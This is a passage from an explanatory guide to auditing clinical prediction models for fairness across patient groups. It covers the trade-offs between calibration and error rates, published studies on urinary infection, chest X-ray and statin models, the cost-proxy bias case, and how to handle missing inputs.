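FPR and FNR are a group's false-positive and false-negative rates, PPV is its positive predictive value, and p is its prevalence. The identity follows from counting patients. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. Multiplying the two gives false alarms as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who are healthy, gives FPR.

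For group A at the 20% threshold:

FPR = 0.12/0.88 × 0.70/0.30 × 0.50 = 0.159

This matches the 140 false alarms among 880 healthy patients.

At this threshold, a flag is correct 30% of the time in both groups, a condition called predictive parity. If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different prevalence, the identity implies that they can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, unless the model's flags are always correct or it finds no ill patients. More data or a better algorithm can't remove this constraint unless it makes every flag correct.

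Suppose the hospital wanted group B to have the same 50% false-negative rate as group A. It would have to leave 250 of the 600 group B patients at 30% risk unflagged, even though it flags every group A patient at that risk. The false-positive rate in group B would still be 31%, nearly twice group A's.

Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity either. At the 10% threshold, the positive predictive value in the example is 22.5% for group A and 27.9% for group B, because a larger share of group B's flagged patients are at 30% risk.

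Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both findings could be true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

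*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result that doesn't involve a threshold. If scores are calibrated within each group and prevalence differs between groups, the groups can't have equal average scores among both ill patients and healthy patients unless prediction is perfect. In the two-group example, the average score for ill patients is 20% in group A and 27% in group B, and for healthy patients it is 11% in group A and 19% in group B.

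### What a gap says about fairness

An auditor who finds a performance gap between groups needs to know whether a better model would have it too. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, showed that even an ideal model generally performs differently in different groups, however large and representative the data. An ideal model here is one that gives each patient the true probability of the outcome for someone with that patient's inputs.

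The expected gaps depend on how the groups differ. In the simplest case, the groups have different mixes of patients, but the same inputs imply the same risk in both. The ideal model is then calibrated in each group and has unequal error rates, as in the two-group example. In other cases, the same inputs imply different risks, perhaps because one group is more exposed to a cause of disease that isn't among the model's inputs. A model that ignores group membership will then be miscalibrated in at least one group. If a disease is more common in one group, but test results have the same distribution in both groups among ill patients and among healthy patients, a model that ignores group membership will have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in each group, but its calibration will differ between them.

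Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison to distinguish these cases. The auditor weights patients so that the overall population has the same mix of inputs or scores as the group in question, then recalculates performance. In the two-group example, it is simpler to reweight group A to match group B. Counting each group A patient scored at 5% or 15% as half a patient, and each one scored at 30% as three, gives group A 300, 100 and 600 patients at the three levels of risk, the same as group B. At the 20% threshold, group A's false-negative rate becomes 14% and its false-positive rate 53%, matching group B's, so the difference in risk distributions explains the whole gap. If a gap had remained, patients with the same score would have had different risks in the two groups.

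They tried the method on simulated data and American census data, but not on clinical records. In the census data, inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting income than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

A model can pass this comparison and still serve a group badly. Suppose developers leave out a blood test that is the best sign of the disease in group A. The scores may still be calibrated in both groups, in which case weighting by score would explain the gap. But a model that included the test would have found more of group A's ill patients. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparisons can't always distinguish poor fit from differences that would remain in an ideal model.

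Equal error rates can also be misleading, especially when the recorded outcome is wrong more often in one group. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose only 50 of those in the second group. In an audit based on recorded diagnoses, a model that flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in each group appears equally sensitive in both. But if it flags only 10 of the 50 undiagnosed patients, its true sensitivity in the second group is 50%.

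A well-known American model used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* that the model underestimated the needs of Black patients because costs did not reflect their unequal access to care. The emergency admission model may have a similar problem, because its outcome is the hospital's decision to admit, which depends on local practice as well as on how ill the patient is.

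### Urinary infections in 19 patient groups

Emergency doctors often have to decide whether a patient has a urinary tract infection before the urine culture result is available. Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, built a model for this decision and compared its errors with doctors' errors. They used 149,449 visits to nine emergency departments in one American health system. All the patients were adults who had a urinalysis and a culture and then went home.

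The model estimates the probability of a positive culture from the urinalysis results and the site that tested the sample. It doesn't use age, sex, race or medical history. Its AUROC was 0.93. The researchers grouped patients by combination of age, sex, race and ethnicity, and compared the 19 groups with at least 2,000 patients.

To choose a threshold, Iscoe and colleagues lowered it one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than doctors did in every group, which first happened at 28%. They describe the choice as an analytic exercise and do not recommend the threshold for practice.

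| Measure | Model at 28% | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 32% | 36.6% |
| False-positive rate | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Variation in accuracy across groups | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| Variation in diagnostic odds ratio across groups | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The model had lower rates of both errors in all 19 groups. The lower false-negative rates are partly due to the method, since the researchers adjusted the threshold until they got them. The method did not guarantee lower false-positive rates, so those are better evidence for the model.

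The errors followed a similar pattern to those in the two-group example. For both the model and the doctors, White non-Hispanic men and women aged 85 or over had the highest false-positive rates and the lowest false-negative rates. The three groups with the lowest false-positive rates were all men aged 18 to 44. By the study's definition, 21% of visits by patients aged 85 or over involved an infection, compared with 12% of visits by patients aged 18 to 44. These figures are close to the prevalences in groups B and A. Iscoe and colleagues suggest other causes, such as the difficulty of getting a clean urine sample from older patients and differences in how often people carry bacteria without symptoms.

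The researchers tested two other thresholds. One was 42.3%, the probability at which half of the primary care clinicians in an earlier study would treat. The other was 15%, which maximizes Youden's index. In a calibrated model, this threshold is expected to be close to the proportion of positive cultures, which was 15.1%. If the score is treated as the probability of infection, a 15% threshold implies that finding one infection is worth about 5.7 false alarms. This figure falls to 2.6 at 28% and 1.4 at 42.3%.

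Whether the model or the doctors varied less across groups depended on the threshold and the measure. The table shows the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across groups divided by the mean. At the 28% threshold, the model varied less than the doctors in accuracy but more in the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive diagnosis in infected patients divided by the odds in uninfected patients. The intervals were too wide to settle either comparison. For accuracy, they ran from 0 to 0.36 for the model and from 0 to 0.40 for the doctors.

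Matos and colleagues advise against comparing groups by accuracy and consider the coefficient of variation hard to interpret for sensitivity. A hospital would learn more from each group's two error rates than from either measure.

The study's definition of infection also favoured the prediction model. A patient counted as infected only if the culture was positive and a language model found at least one sign or symptom in the doctor's notes. The prediction model's final diagnosis used the same check. In 17,736 visits, the check found no signs or symptoms, so the study classed these patients as uninfected and the prediction model, which could not flag them, was automatically correct. Yet 2,441 of them had positive cultures, and a doctor who diagnosed an infection in any of the 17,736 visits was counted as wrong.

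The researchers repeated the analysis after removing the symptom check from both the definition of infection and the model, so that every positive culture counted as an infection. The model still made both types of error less often than doctors in every group, but its advantage in false positives was smaller. The shared symptom check therefore seems to explain only part of the model's advantage.

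The figures for doctors are also approximate. The researchers inferred each doctor's diagnosis from recorded diagnoses and antibiotic prescriptions, so a doctor who suspected an infection but waited for the culture could count as having missed it. The comparison also left out some patients because each group needed at least 2,000 visits. American Indian or Alaska Native patients made only 488 visits, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients made 475.

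### Rare findings on chest X-rays

A chest X-ray model can look for many findings at once, with a separate threshold for each. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how these thresholds affect the rarest findings. They kept a model's scores fixed and compared thresholds that maximize F1 with thresholds that maximize sensitivity in the worst-served group. To limit false alarms, the second set of thresholds also had to meet a minimum positive predictive value of 5% or 10%.

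| Dataset | Threshold rule | Rare findings missed | Flags for rare findings per 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Maximum F1 | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR | Worst group, 10% minimum | 31.3% | 18.2 |
| VinDr-CXR | Worst group, 5% minimum | 26.9% | 38.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Maximum F1 | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Worst group, 10% minimum | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Worst group, 5% minimum | 74.1% | 19.3 |

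In VinDr-CXR, changing only the thresholds cut the share of rare findings missed from 47% to 27% but raised the number of flags almost eightfold, to 38.9 per 100 studies. The test set had 1,500 images and 56 rare findings, so more than nine in ten of those flags had to be wrong. The intermediate rule achieved most of the improvement with less than half as many flags.

These results are imprecise because each of the five rare findings had only 3 to 19 examples. The missed share is an average that gives each finding equal weight, so a single image of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) could change it by almost seven percentage points. The 95% interval for the improvement from the new thresholds ran from 4 to 35 points.

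The subgroup results are even less certain. The false-negative rate for the worse-served sex fell from 50.7% to 15.7%, which is lower than the final rate for all patients. The worse group's rate can't normally be lower than the overall rate, but the subgroup figures leave out many patients because only 49% of the test images had usable information on sex. Age was missing for 69% of the images.

MIMIC-CXR provides a larger test, with 78,946 images and 2,889 rare findings. The same change of thresholds reduced the share of rare findings missed from 87% to 74%, a smaller improvement, and tripled the number of flags. In the worst-served racial group, the model still missed 88%. Moving the thresholds helped more than changing the training method. All five training methods tested missed between 85% and 89% when the thresholds were set to maximize F1.

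Pham and colleagues describe the threshold as a clinical policy choice and want audits to report the workload it creates.

### Carrying out the audit

Before looking at results, the audit team should write down the groups, the outcome and the thresholds it will examine. If the team chooses groups after seeing the results, it can easily mistake a chance difference for a real one. It should also record how many patients are missing data on race, sex or any other characteristic used to define the groups.

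The team then decides which error matters most for the action the model triggers. For a sepsis alert, *KAISEN*, a study of audit methods on synthetic data (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), suggests comparing the share of cases missed in each group at a fixed alarm rate, because delayed treatment can be fatal. It adds that false positives can also be serious for a score that predicts death in hospital, since they may prompt premature conversations about end-of-life care.

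The main output of this analysis is a pair of graphs that plot the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate against the threshold, with a line for each group. The team marks the proposed threshold and the range that clinicians consider reasonable. Results at one threshold can mislead, because groups with similar error rates at a threshold of 20% may have very different ones at 15%. Markus plotted the differences between men and women across thresholds in this way.

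Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics in 42 articles on clinical prediction models, and 33 of them depended on a threshold. They consider comparing sensitivity across groups useful if the report also gives the false-positive rate. They advise against equalized odds, which combines the two, because the result is hard to interpret. Only one of the 63 metrics, net benefit calculated separately for each group, measured clinical usefulness.

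In the two-group example, net benefit at the 20% threshold is 0.025 in group A and 0.075 in group B. Group A's is expected to be lower because fewer of its patients are ill. In both groups, the model does better than acting on no one and better than acting on everyone, which has a net benefit of −0.100 in group A and 0.013 in group B. If the model did worse than either alternative in some group, that would be more concerning than unequal error rates.

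**Calibration by group.** For each group, the team plots observed risk against predicted risk and focuses on the region around the threshold. If patients scored at 20% have an observed risk of 20% in one group and 12% in another, the hospital is applying different standards to the two groups, even though it uses one threshold. A plot is better than a single summary number. Sutariya and Petersen point out that the most common one, expected calibration error, changes with sample size, so two equally well-calibrated groups of different sizes can get different values.

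The report should give the number of patients used to calculate each rate. The precision of a false-negative rate depends on the number of ill patients in the group, which may be far smaller than the group. Group A's rate of 50% at the 20% threshold comes from 60 missed patients out of 120 who were ill, with a 95% interval from 41% to 59%. If the hospital had missed 6 out of 12, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 25% to 75%.

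Finding small gaps takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 75%, an audit needs about 1,100 ill patients in each group, or 11,000 patients in total per group if prevalence is 10%. Roy and colleagues warn that an audit may find no gap only because the groups were too small. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study comparing two kinds of clinical model, only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for an adequate test. Its simulations also showed that standard 95% intervals are too narrow in very small groups. With ten patients, they contained the true value 91.4% of the time. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses for rates such as sensitivity, is better for small groups.

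*Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculated error rates only for groups with at least 30 people who had the outcome and 30 who did not. Even with this minimum, the counts can overstate the evidence if the same patients appear more than once. In one comparison, the 43 and 31 readmissions in the two smallest groups came from only 38 and 24 patients.

The same study ran identical models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap between groups stayed on the same side of a 0.05 limit. Six of the 17 gaps whose interval included the limit changed sides, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. So a hospital that sets a maximum acceptable gap should treat the result as undecided when the interval includes that maximum.

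Testing many groups also makes false positives more likely. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 62% chance of at least one "significant" difference even if no real differences exist. Sutariya and Petersen use a standard correction, the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

**Intersecting groups.** Separate results for age, sex and race can hide a problem that affects, for example, older Black women. Combining the characteristics produces many small groups, which auditors often drop or merge into a category such as "other". *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead uses regression to estimate performance, with intervals, even in groups with fewer than 25 observations.

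Auditors should be cautious about naming the worst-served group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, repeated audits of models built on American census data, changing only the random seed, which also altered the sample. The worst-served combination of race and sex changed in 58% of comparisons. Tomar recommends reporting how often such a result changes when the audit is repeated. A hospital can do this by resampling its patients and counting how often each group is the worst served.

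The team should run all these checks on the data the model will receive in use, since inputs may be missing more often in some groups.

Matos and colleagues prefer to judge results by whether every group meets a minimum standard, rather than whether all groups perform equally. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example decides that it must not miss more than 40% of ill patients in any group. The 20% threshold fails in group A, where even the lower end of the interval for the false-negative rate is 41%. At the 10% threshold, group A's false-negative rate is 25%, with an interval from 18% to 33%, so both groups meet the standard. The hospital would then have to decide whether the extra false alarms were acceptable.

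## Deciding what to do about unequal error rates

A hospital that finds a gap in error rates between groups can keep one threshold for everyone, recalibrate the scores by group, set a different threshold for each group, force the error rates to match, or collect better data on the patients it serves worst. The right choice depends on why the gap exists.

In the two-group example, the hospital wanted to miss no more than 40% of ill patients in either group, and lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% for everyone achieved that. But if the hospital's harm ratio is 1/4, the change cuts net benefit from 0.025 to 0.0125 in group A and from 0.075 to 0.069 in group B. The extra patients this flags all have a 15% risk, and acting on them does more harm than good at that harm ratio.

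### Keeping one threshold

The same threshold is best for every group if the scores are calibrated in each group and the harm ratio is the same in each. The threshold follows from the harm ratio, so it doesn't depend on how many other members of a patient's group are at high or low risk. If the hospital flagged group A patients at 15% risk but not group B patients at 15% risk, it would be treating patients with the same amount to gain differently.

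The gap in error rates remains under a single threshold, and the hospital should report it. The hospital also has to check that the recorded outcome is equally accurate in each group and that staff can act on everyone above the threshold. If either is untrue, the argument for a single threshold is weaker.

### Recalibrating by group

Recalibration by group is justified when the scores are accurate in one group but not in another. For each group, an analyst fits a curve that converts the original score into the observed risk, then applies the shared threshold to the converted scores.

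A model can overestimate or underestimate a group's risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, points out that a model that overestimates surgical risk in one group will steer patients in that group away from operations that would help them.

Recalibrating a model once for the whole population may not correct its errors in every group. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* (2026) describes a model that predicts low blood sodium in older adults. After a single overall recalibration, the largest remaining error was in people aged 65 to 69, whose observed odds of the condition were about a third lower than predicted. The absolute difference was tiny because the condition was rare.

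Simple rules can be miscalibrated too. Age is a rough measure of risk, so the same age limit can correspond to different risks in different groups. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites American research finding that mammography screening would have to start ten years earlier in Black patients than in White patients to achieve similar detection rates.

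### Setting different thresholds because the harms differ

Different thresholds for different groups of patients are justified when the treatment affects those groups differently. The threshold was 10% for the drug in the earlier example, which lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the side effect were twice as common in patients over 80, their threshold would be 20%.

The same reasoning could justify a lower threshold for group A. If group A's harm ratio were 1/9 instead of 1/4, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% would raise its net benefit from 0.044 to 0.056. The hospital would need evidence that a missed case is more harmful in that group, or a false alarm less harmful, and a high false-negative rate is not evidence of either.

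Iscoe and colleagues' threshold for urinary infections had no such evidence behind it, because they chose it by comparing error rates.

The stakes can also differ between groups with the same threshold. If the benefit of a correct flag and the harm of a false alarm are both twice as large in one group, the harm ratio is unchanged, but each unit of net benefit is worth twice as much there. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) shows that overall net benefit can then rank two strategies in the wrong order. Suppose a new model raises net benefit by 0.010 in the group with double stakes and lowers it by 0.015 in another group of the same size. Average net benefit falls, but patients gain overall, because 2 × 0.010 is more than 0.015. A hospital comparing models should therefore look at each group's result before averaging.

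### Forcing error rates to be equal

Equalized odds requires groups to have the same false-negative and false-positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal false-negative rates. To reduce gaps in these rates, developers can adjust the thresholds of a finished model or add a penalty during training that grows with the gap.

The table shows the trade-offs of narrowing or closing the gap in false-negative rates in the two-group example, with a harm ratio of 1/4.

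| Policy | Group A missed | Group B missed | Group A net benefit | Group B net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% threshold for both | 50% | 14% | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 10% for A, 20% for B | 25% | 14% | 0.0125 | 0.075 |
| As above, and flag 257 of A's 600 patients at 5% risk | 14% | 14% | −0.036 | 0.075 |
| 20% for both, but ignore 250 of B's 600 patients at 30% risk | 50% | 50% | 0.025 | 0.044 |

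Lowering group A's threshold to 10% finds 30 more ill patients and causes 170 more false alarms. If four false alarms do as much harm as missing one ill patient, the extra false alarms do as much harm as missing 42.5, so the group loses more than it gains. The false-negative rate and net benefit both halve. Closing the gap completely makes the model worse for group A than having no model, because the hospital has to act on hundreds of people at 5% risk.

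In the last row, the hospital achieves equality by missing 75 more ill patients in group B, without benefiting anyone in group A. Critics call this levelling down. The false-positive rates still differ under both of the last two policies, so neither achieves equalized odds.

Researchers compared equalized odds with group recalibration using the American guidelines on statins, which lower cholesterol. Under the guidelines, doctors consider a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%, and high-intensity treatment when it is above 20%. The researchers took data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six American cohort studies and divided the people into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black.

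One study compared an ordinary logistic regression model, the same model recalibrated in each group, and a model trained with a penalty for unequal error rates at the two thresholds. It then estimated the actual risk of people whose scores were exactly at each threshold.

| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
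| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

With the equalized odds model, a doctor following the guidelines would offer statins to some people at about 4% risk and might not consider high-intensity treatment until a patient's risk was about 44% (95% interval 33% to 54%). This problem was not apparent from the AUROC, which was 0.822 for the equalized odds model and 0.827 for the ordinary one.

At the 7.5% threshold, recalibration brought the scores closer to the guidelines but widened the gaps in error rates. The standard deviation of the four groups' false-negative rates rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. Recalibration also made some scores less accurate. Among Black men, a score of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% after it, although the second estimate is very imprecise. The researchers suspected that they had too few high-risk people to fit the curves,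 since only 2,562 people were available for recalibration. A hospital with few patients in a group may do better to keep that group's original scores if they are nearly right.

Some of the same researchers then predicted the same ten-year risk using far more data, the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*). They could not observe the full ten years for about four in five patients, mostly because of gaps in follow-up, such as a change of insurer or the start of statin treatment, so they weighted the remaining patients to compensate.

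Their baseline was a single model trained in the usual way on everyone. They compared it with separate models for each group, models penalized for differences in performance between groups, models trained to do as well as possible in the worst-served group, and models penalized for violating equalized odds. They calculated net benefit at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds, assuming that a statin lowers a patient's risk by 27.5%.

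No alternative consistently beat the baseline. Some gave a slightly higher net benefit in some groups, but only because their scores were better calibrated. Once the researchers corrected each model's thresholds for miscalibration, no alternative had a higher net benefit than the baseline in any group.

Small equalized odds penalties did little harm and even improved calibration, because the baseline model overestimated risk. Large penalties clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. They pushed scores towards the average risk, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Correcting the thresholds for this miscalibration recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the gaps in error rates returned.

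Pfohl and colleagues assumed that any errors in recording the outcome are the same in every group and that limited staff or money does not restrict the choice of threshold. In arguing for a single threshold, they also assumed that the benefits and harms at a given risk are the same in every group, which they call a strong assumption in the published version of the paper. They acknowledge that calibration doesn't show how much benefit patients lose when a model predicts poorly in their group.

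### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The earlier American model predicted the wrong outcome because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme that offered extra nursing and primary care appointments, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile for it.

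The model was well calibrated for costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. An auditor checking calibration against the recorded outcome would have found almost nothing to correct.

When the researchers measured illness, however, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Because the model predicted costs accurately, it was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs, even though it did not use race as an input.

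To estimate the effect on access, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Recalibrating the scores by group would not have helped, because they already matched costs. Equalized odds could also have misled the hospital if it had defined a missed patient as one with high costs and no flag. Pfohl and colleagues cite this case and advise auditors to look for an outcome that is measured equally well in every group. The programme may also have violated their assumption about resources, because it was expensive and used a percentile cut-off, which admits a fixed share of patients however ill they are.

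The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted costs and 26.7% in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at finding patients with high costs. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's.

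Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

### Measuring what each group gains

Ordinary net benefit is awkward for comparing groups. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does the most damage where the disease is most common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, proposed a version that takes each group's existing burden of disease into account:

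subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the disease's prevalence in the group, and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes in a patient who has it, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. If nobody in a group is treated, the group scores 1 when nobody has the disease and 0 when everyone does.

Suppose λ is 0.5 in the two-group example. Without a model, group A scores 0.880 and group B 0.790, a gap of 0.090. A shared 20% threshold raises both scores and narrows the gap to 0.065, even though the hospital misses a much larger share of ill patients in group A. Equalizing the false-negative rates by ignoring 250 high-risk patients in group B, which has the greater burden of disease, would widen the gap to 0.081.

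Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to lung cancer screening, using data on 480,488 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They assumed that people with a six-year risk of at least 1.5% would have a CT scan and that screening would prevent a fifth of lung cancer deaths. Without screening, the most deprived fifth of people scored 9,933 per 10,000 and the least deprived fifth 9,975. When a model that included deprivation selected people for screening, the scores were 9,938 and 9,976, so the gap fell from 42 to 38. Scanning a random 5% of people would also have narrowed the gap slightly, but by making every group worse off.

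The model flagged 4.8% of people. If the health service could scan only 3%, it would have to choose whom to leave out. The researchers tested different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and everyone else. Among the best available combinations, the most deprived group's score varied by up to 4.2 per 10,000 but the overall score by only 0.8, so the service could favour that group with little loss to the population overall. This is a better argument for different thresholds than a gap in error rates, because with limited capacity the service can't scan everyone who would benefit.

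These results depend on the assumed values of λ and the threshold, and the measure doesn't correct for outcomes that are recorded less accurately in some groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend that developers report the measure routinely. Matos and colleagues consider it promising but want more tests on real data.

### Equal error rates or the greatest benefit for each group

People who favour equal error rates can argue from the position of an ill patient, to whom a missed diagnosis matters more than whether the scores are calibrated. The hospital has a 50% chance of missing the disease if that patient is in group A, compared with 14% in group B.

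They can also point out that a well-calibrated model can still serve a group badly. If the model gave every group A patient a score of 12%, the group's average risk, it would be perfectly calibrated in that group, but a hospital using a 20% threshold would miss all 120 ill patients. A rule that limited the gap in false-negative rates would expose the problem.

*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) argues that because developers usually train models to minimize the average error, signs of disease that matter mainly in a small group have little influence on the model. Equal opportunity constraints can counteract this, and developers should document and clinically justify what they give up in return. The statin results are evidence against relying on such constraints, since neither penalties nor a focus on the worst-served group improved corrected net benefit there,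 although other diseases may be different.

Those who prefer the greatest benefit for each group reply that patients gain nothing from equality achieved by making another group's care worse. Raising sensitivity in the group where it is lower can also hurt that group's members, as the table shows, if it means treating people whose risk is too low to justify treatment. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues prefer to raise net benefit in the groups where it is lowest, without limiting it in the others.

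On the available evidence, benefit is a better basis for setting a threshold than a gap in error rates, provided the recorded outcome is sound. The gap is more useful as a reason to investigate. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (2026) describes a version of this approach, in which the researchers explored new thresholds and reweighted data as extra analyses when either error rate differed by more than ten percentage points between groups.

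### Using race or sex in the rule

If a threshold depends on race, two patients with the same estimated risk can receive different care because of their race. This is the most obvious ethical objection to such a threshold, and discrimination laws in many countries restrict such differences in treatment. A hospital would need legal advice before adopting a race-based threshold, and probably also before adopting one based on sex.

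A rule that doesn't mention race can also cause legal trouble. American law recognizes disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group. A practice fails the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. In the two-group example, the 20% threshold flags 20% of group A and 60% of group B, so it fails. Matos and colleagues caution that meeting the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy the law. They consider European non-discrimination law closer to conditional statistical parity, which compares flag rates among patients who share legitimate clinical characteristics.

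Recalibration by group also uses group membership, so it raises a similar objection. It can flag exactly the same people as applying a different threshold to each group's original scores. The justification differs because recalibration aims to hold everyone to the same standard of risk, whereas applying different thresholds to accurate scores holds groups to different standards.

Past uses of race in medicine give reason for caution. A calculator introduced in 2007 to estimate the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave lower estimates for women identified as African American or Hispanic. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, its use steered non-White women disproportionately towards further caesareans, and the differences behind its lower estimates probably reflected income, education and insurance. Its developers removed race in 2021. *Artificial intelligence and digital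 health equity* (2026) cites another case, in which race-adjusted formulas overestimated kidney function in Black patients and contributed to delays in joining transplant waiting lists.

Leaving race out can also do harm. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used data from 477,558 people, 94% of them white, to build models for deciding who should join a diabetes prevention programme. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian and Black people. Including ethnicity raised the Asian group's subgroup net benefit by 32 per 10,000 (95% interval 16 to 49).

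If a model has versions with and without race, a hospital can test the effect of including race by comparing them on its own patients. PLCOm2012, one of the lung cancer models in *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility* (2026), has a version without race. The comparison should also include patients whose race is unknown, because it is unclear which threshold a group-specific rule would apply to them.

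### Collecting better inputs for the group served worst

Better information can reduce missed cases without lowering the treatment threshold. Suppose a blood test could divide group A's 200 patients at 15% risk into 60 with a 40% risk and 140 with a risk of about 4%. With the threshold still at 20%, the hospital would find 24 more ill patients, with 36 more false alarms. The false-negative rate would fall from 50% to 30%, and net benefit would rise from 0.025 to 0.040. Lowering the threshold to 10% instead of using the test would find six more ill patients than the test would, but with 134 more false alarms.

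In this example, the hospital needs to test only the 200 patients just below the threshold. American statin guidelines similarly encourage further tests when the benefit of treatment is unclear.

Sometimes the shortage is in the data used to build the model. *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026), a study led by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, compared 16 models with the current American criteria for lung cancer screening. Every risk-based strategy was more efficient on average and reduced racial and ethnic differences in efficiency. But Epocrates, a medical reference service, noted in its summary that estimates were less certain for Asian and Hispanic patients, who were underrepresented. A model that worked well in every group would need a larger and more diverse cohort than exists today.

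New data take time and money to collect, so a hospital may have to choose an interim policy. If the blood test is a year away, the hospital in the example could keep the 20% threshold and ask clinicians to review group A patients at 15% risk, or postpone using the model in that group. The model still has a positive net benefit in group A, and those patients would lose that benefit if the hospital postponed it.

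## Why a model loses accuracy when inputs are missing

In the two-group example, an extra blood test let the hospital find more ill patients without lowering its threshold. Losing an input makes the hospital miss more ill patients at the same threshold. How much accuracy the model loses depends on why the input is missing, which patients lack it and what the software puts in its place. A hospital should find out all three for every input before it uses a model.

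### An inventory of the inputs

The inventory is a table with one row per input. The example below covers four inputs of an imaginary model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model scores patients at two sites, half an hour after they reach the emergency department.

| Input | Who records it | When it reaches the model | Sites | Patients who lack it | What the software inserts |
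|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Reception staff | Before the score | Both | Unidentified patients | Nothing; it returns no score |
| Pulse | Nurse | Within minutes, or hours later on a busy shift | Both | A few, mostly at busy times | The last recorded value |
| Lactate | Laboratory | About an hour after the blood draw | Main site only | Anyone whose doctor didn't order it | A normal value |
| Past diagnoses | Doctors at earlier visits | Before the score | Both | New patients and those treated elsewhere | "No disease" |

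The last column is often the hardest to fill in. *Addressing missingness in predictive models that use electronic health record data*, a review, describes the algorithms in record systems as mostly unregulated and often opaque to their users. The hospital may have to ask the vendor, or send the model an invented patient with one input left blank and check the score. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, cite a 2017 review of 107 prediction tools, 49 of which did not account for missing data. They also describe a common practice of inserting a normal value when nobody ordered a test, assuming the result would have been normal.

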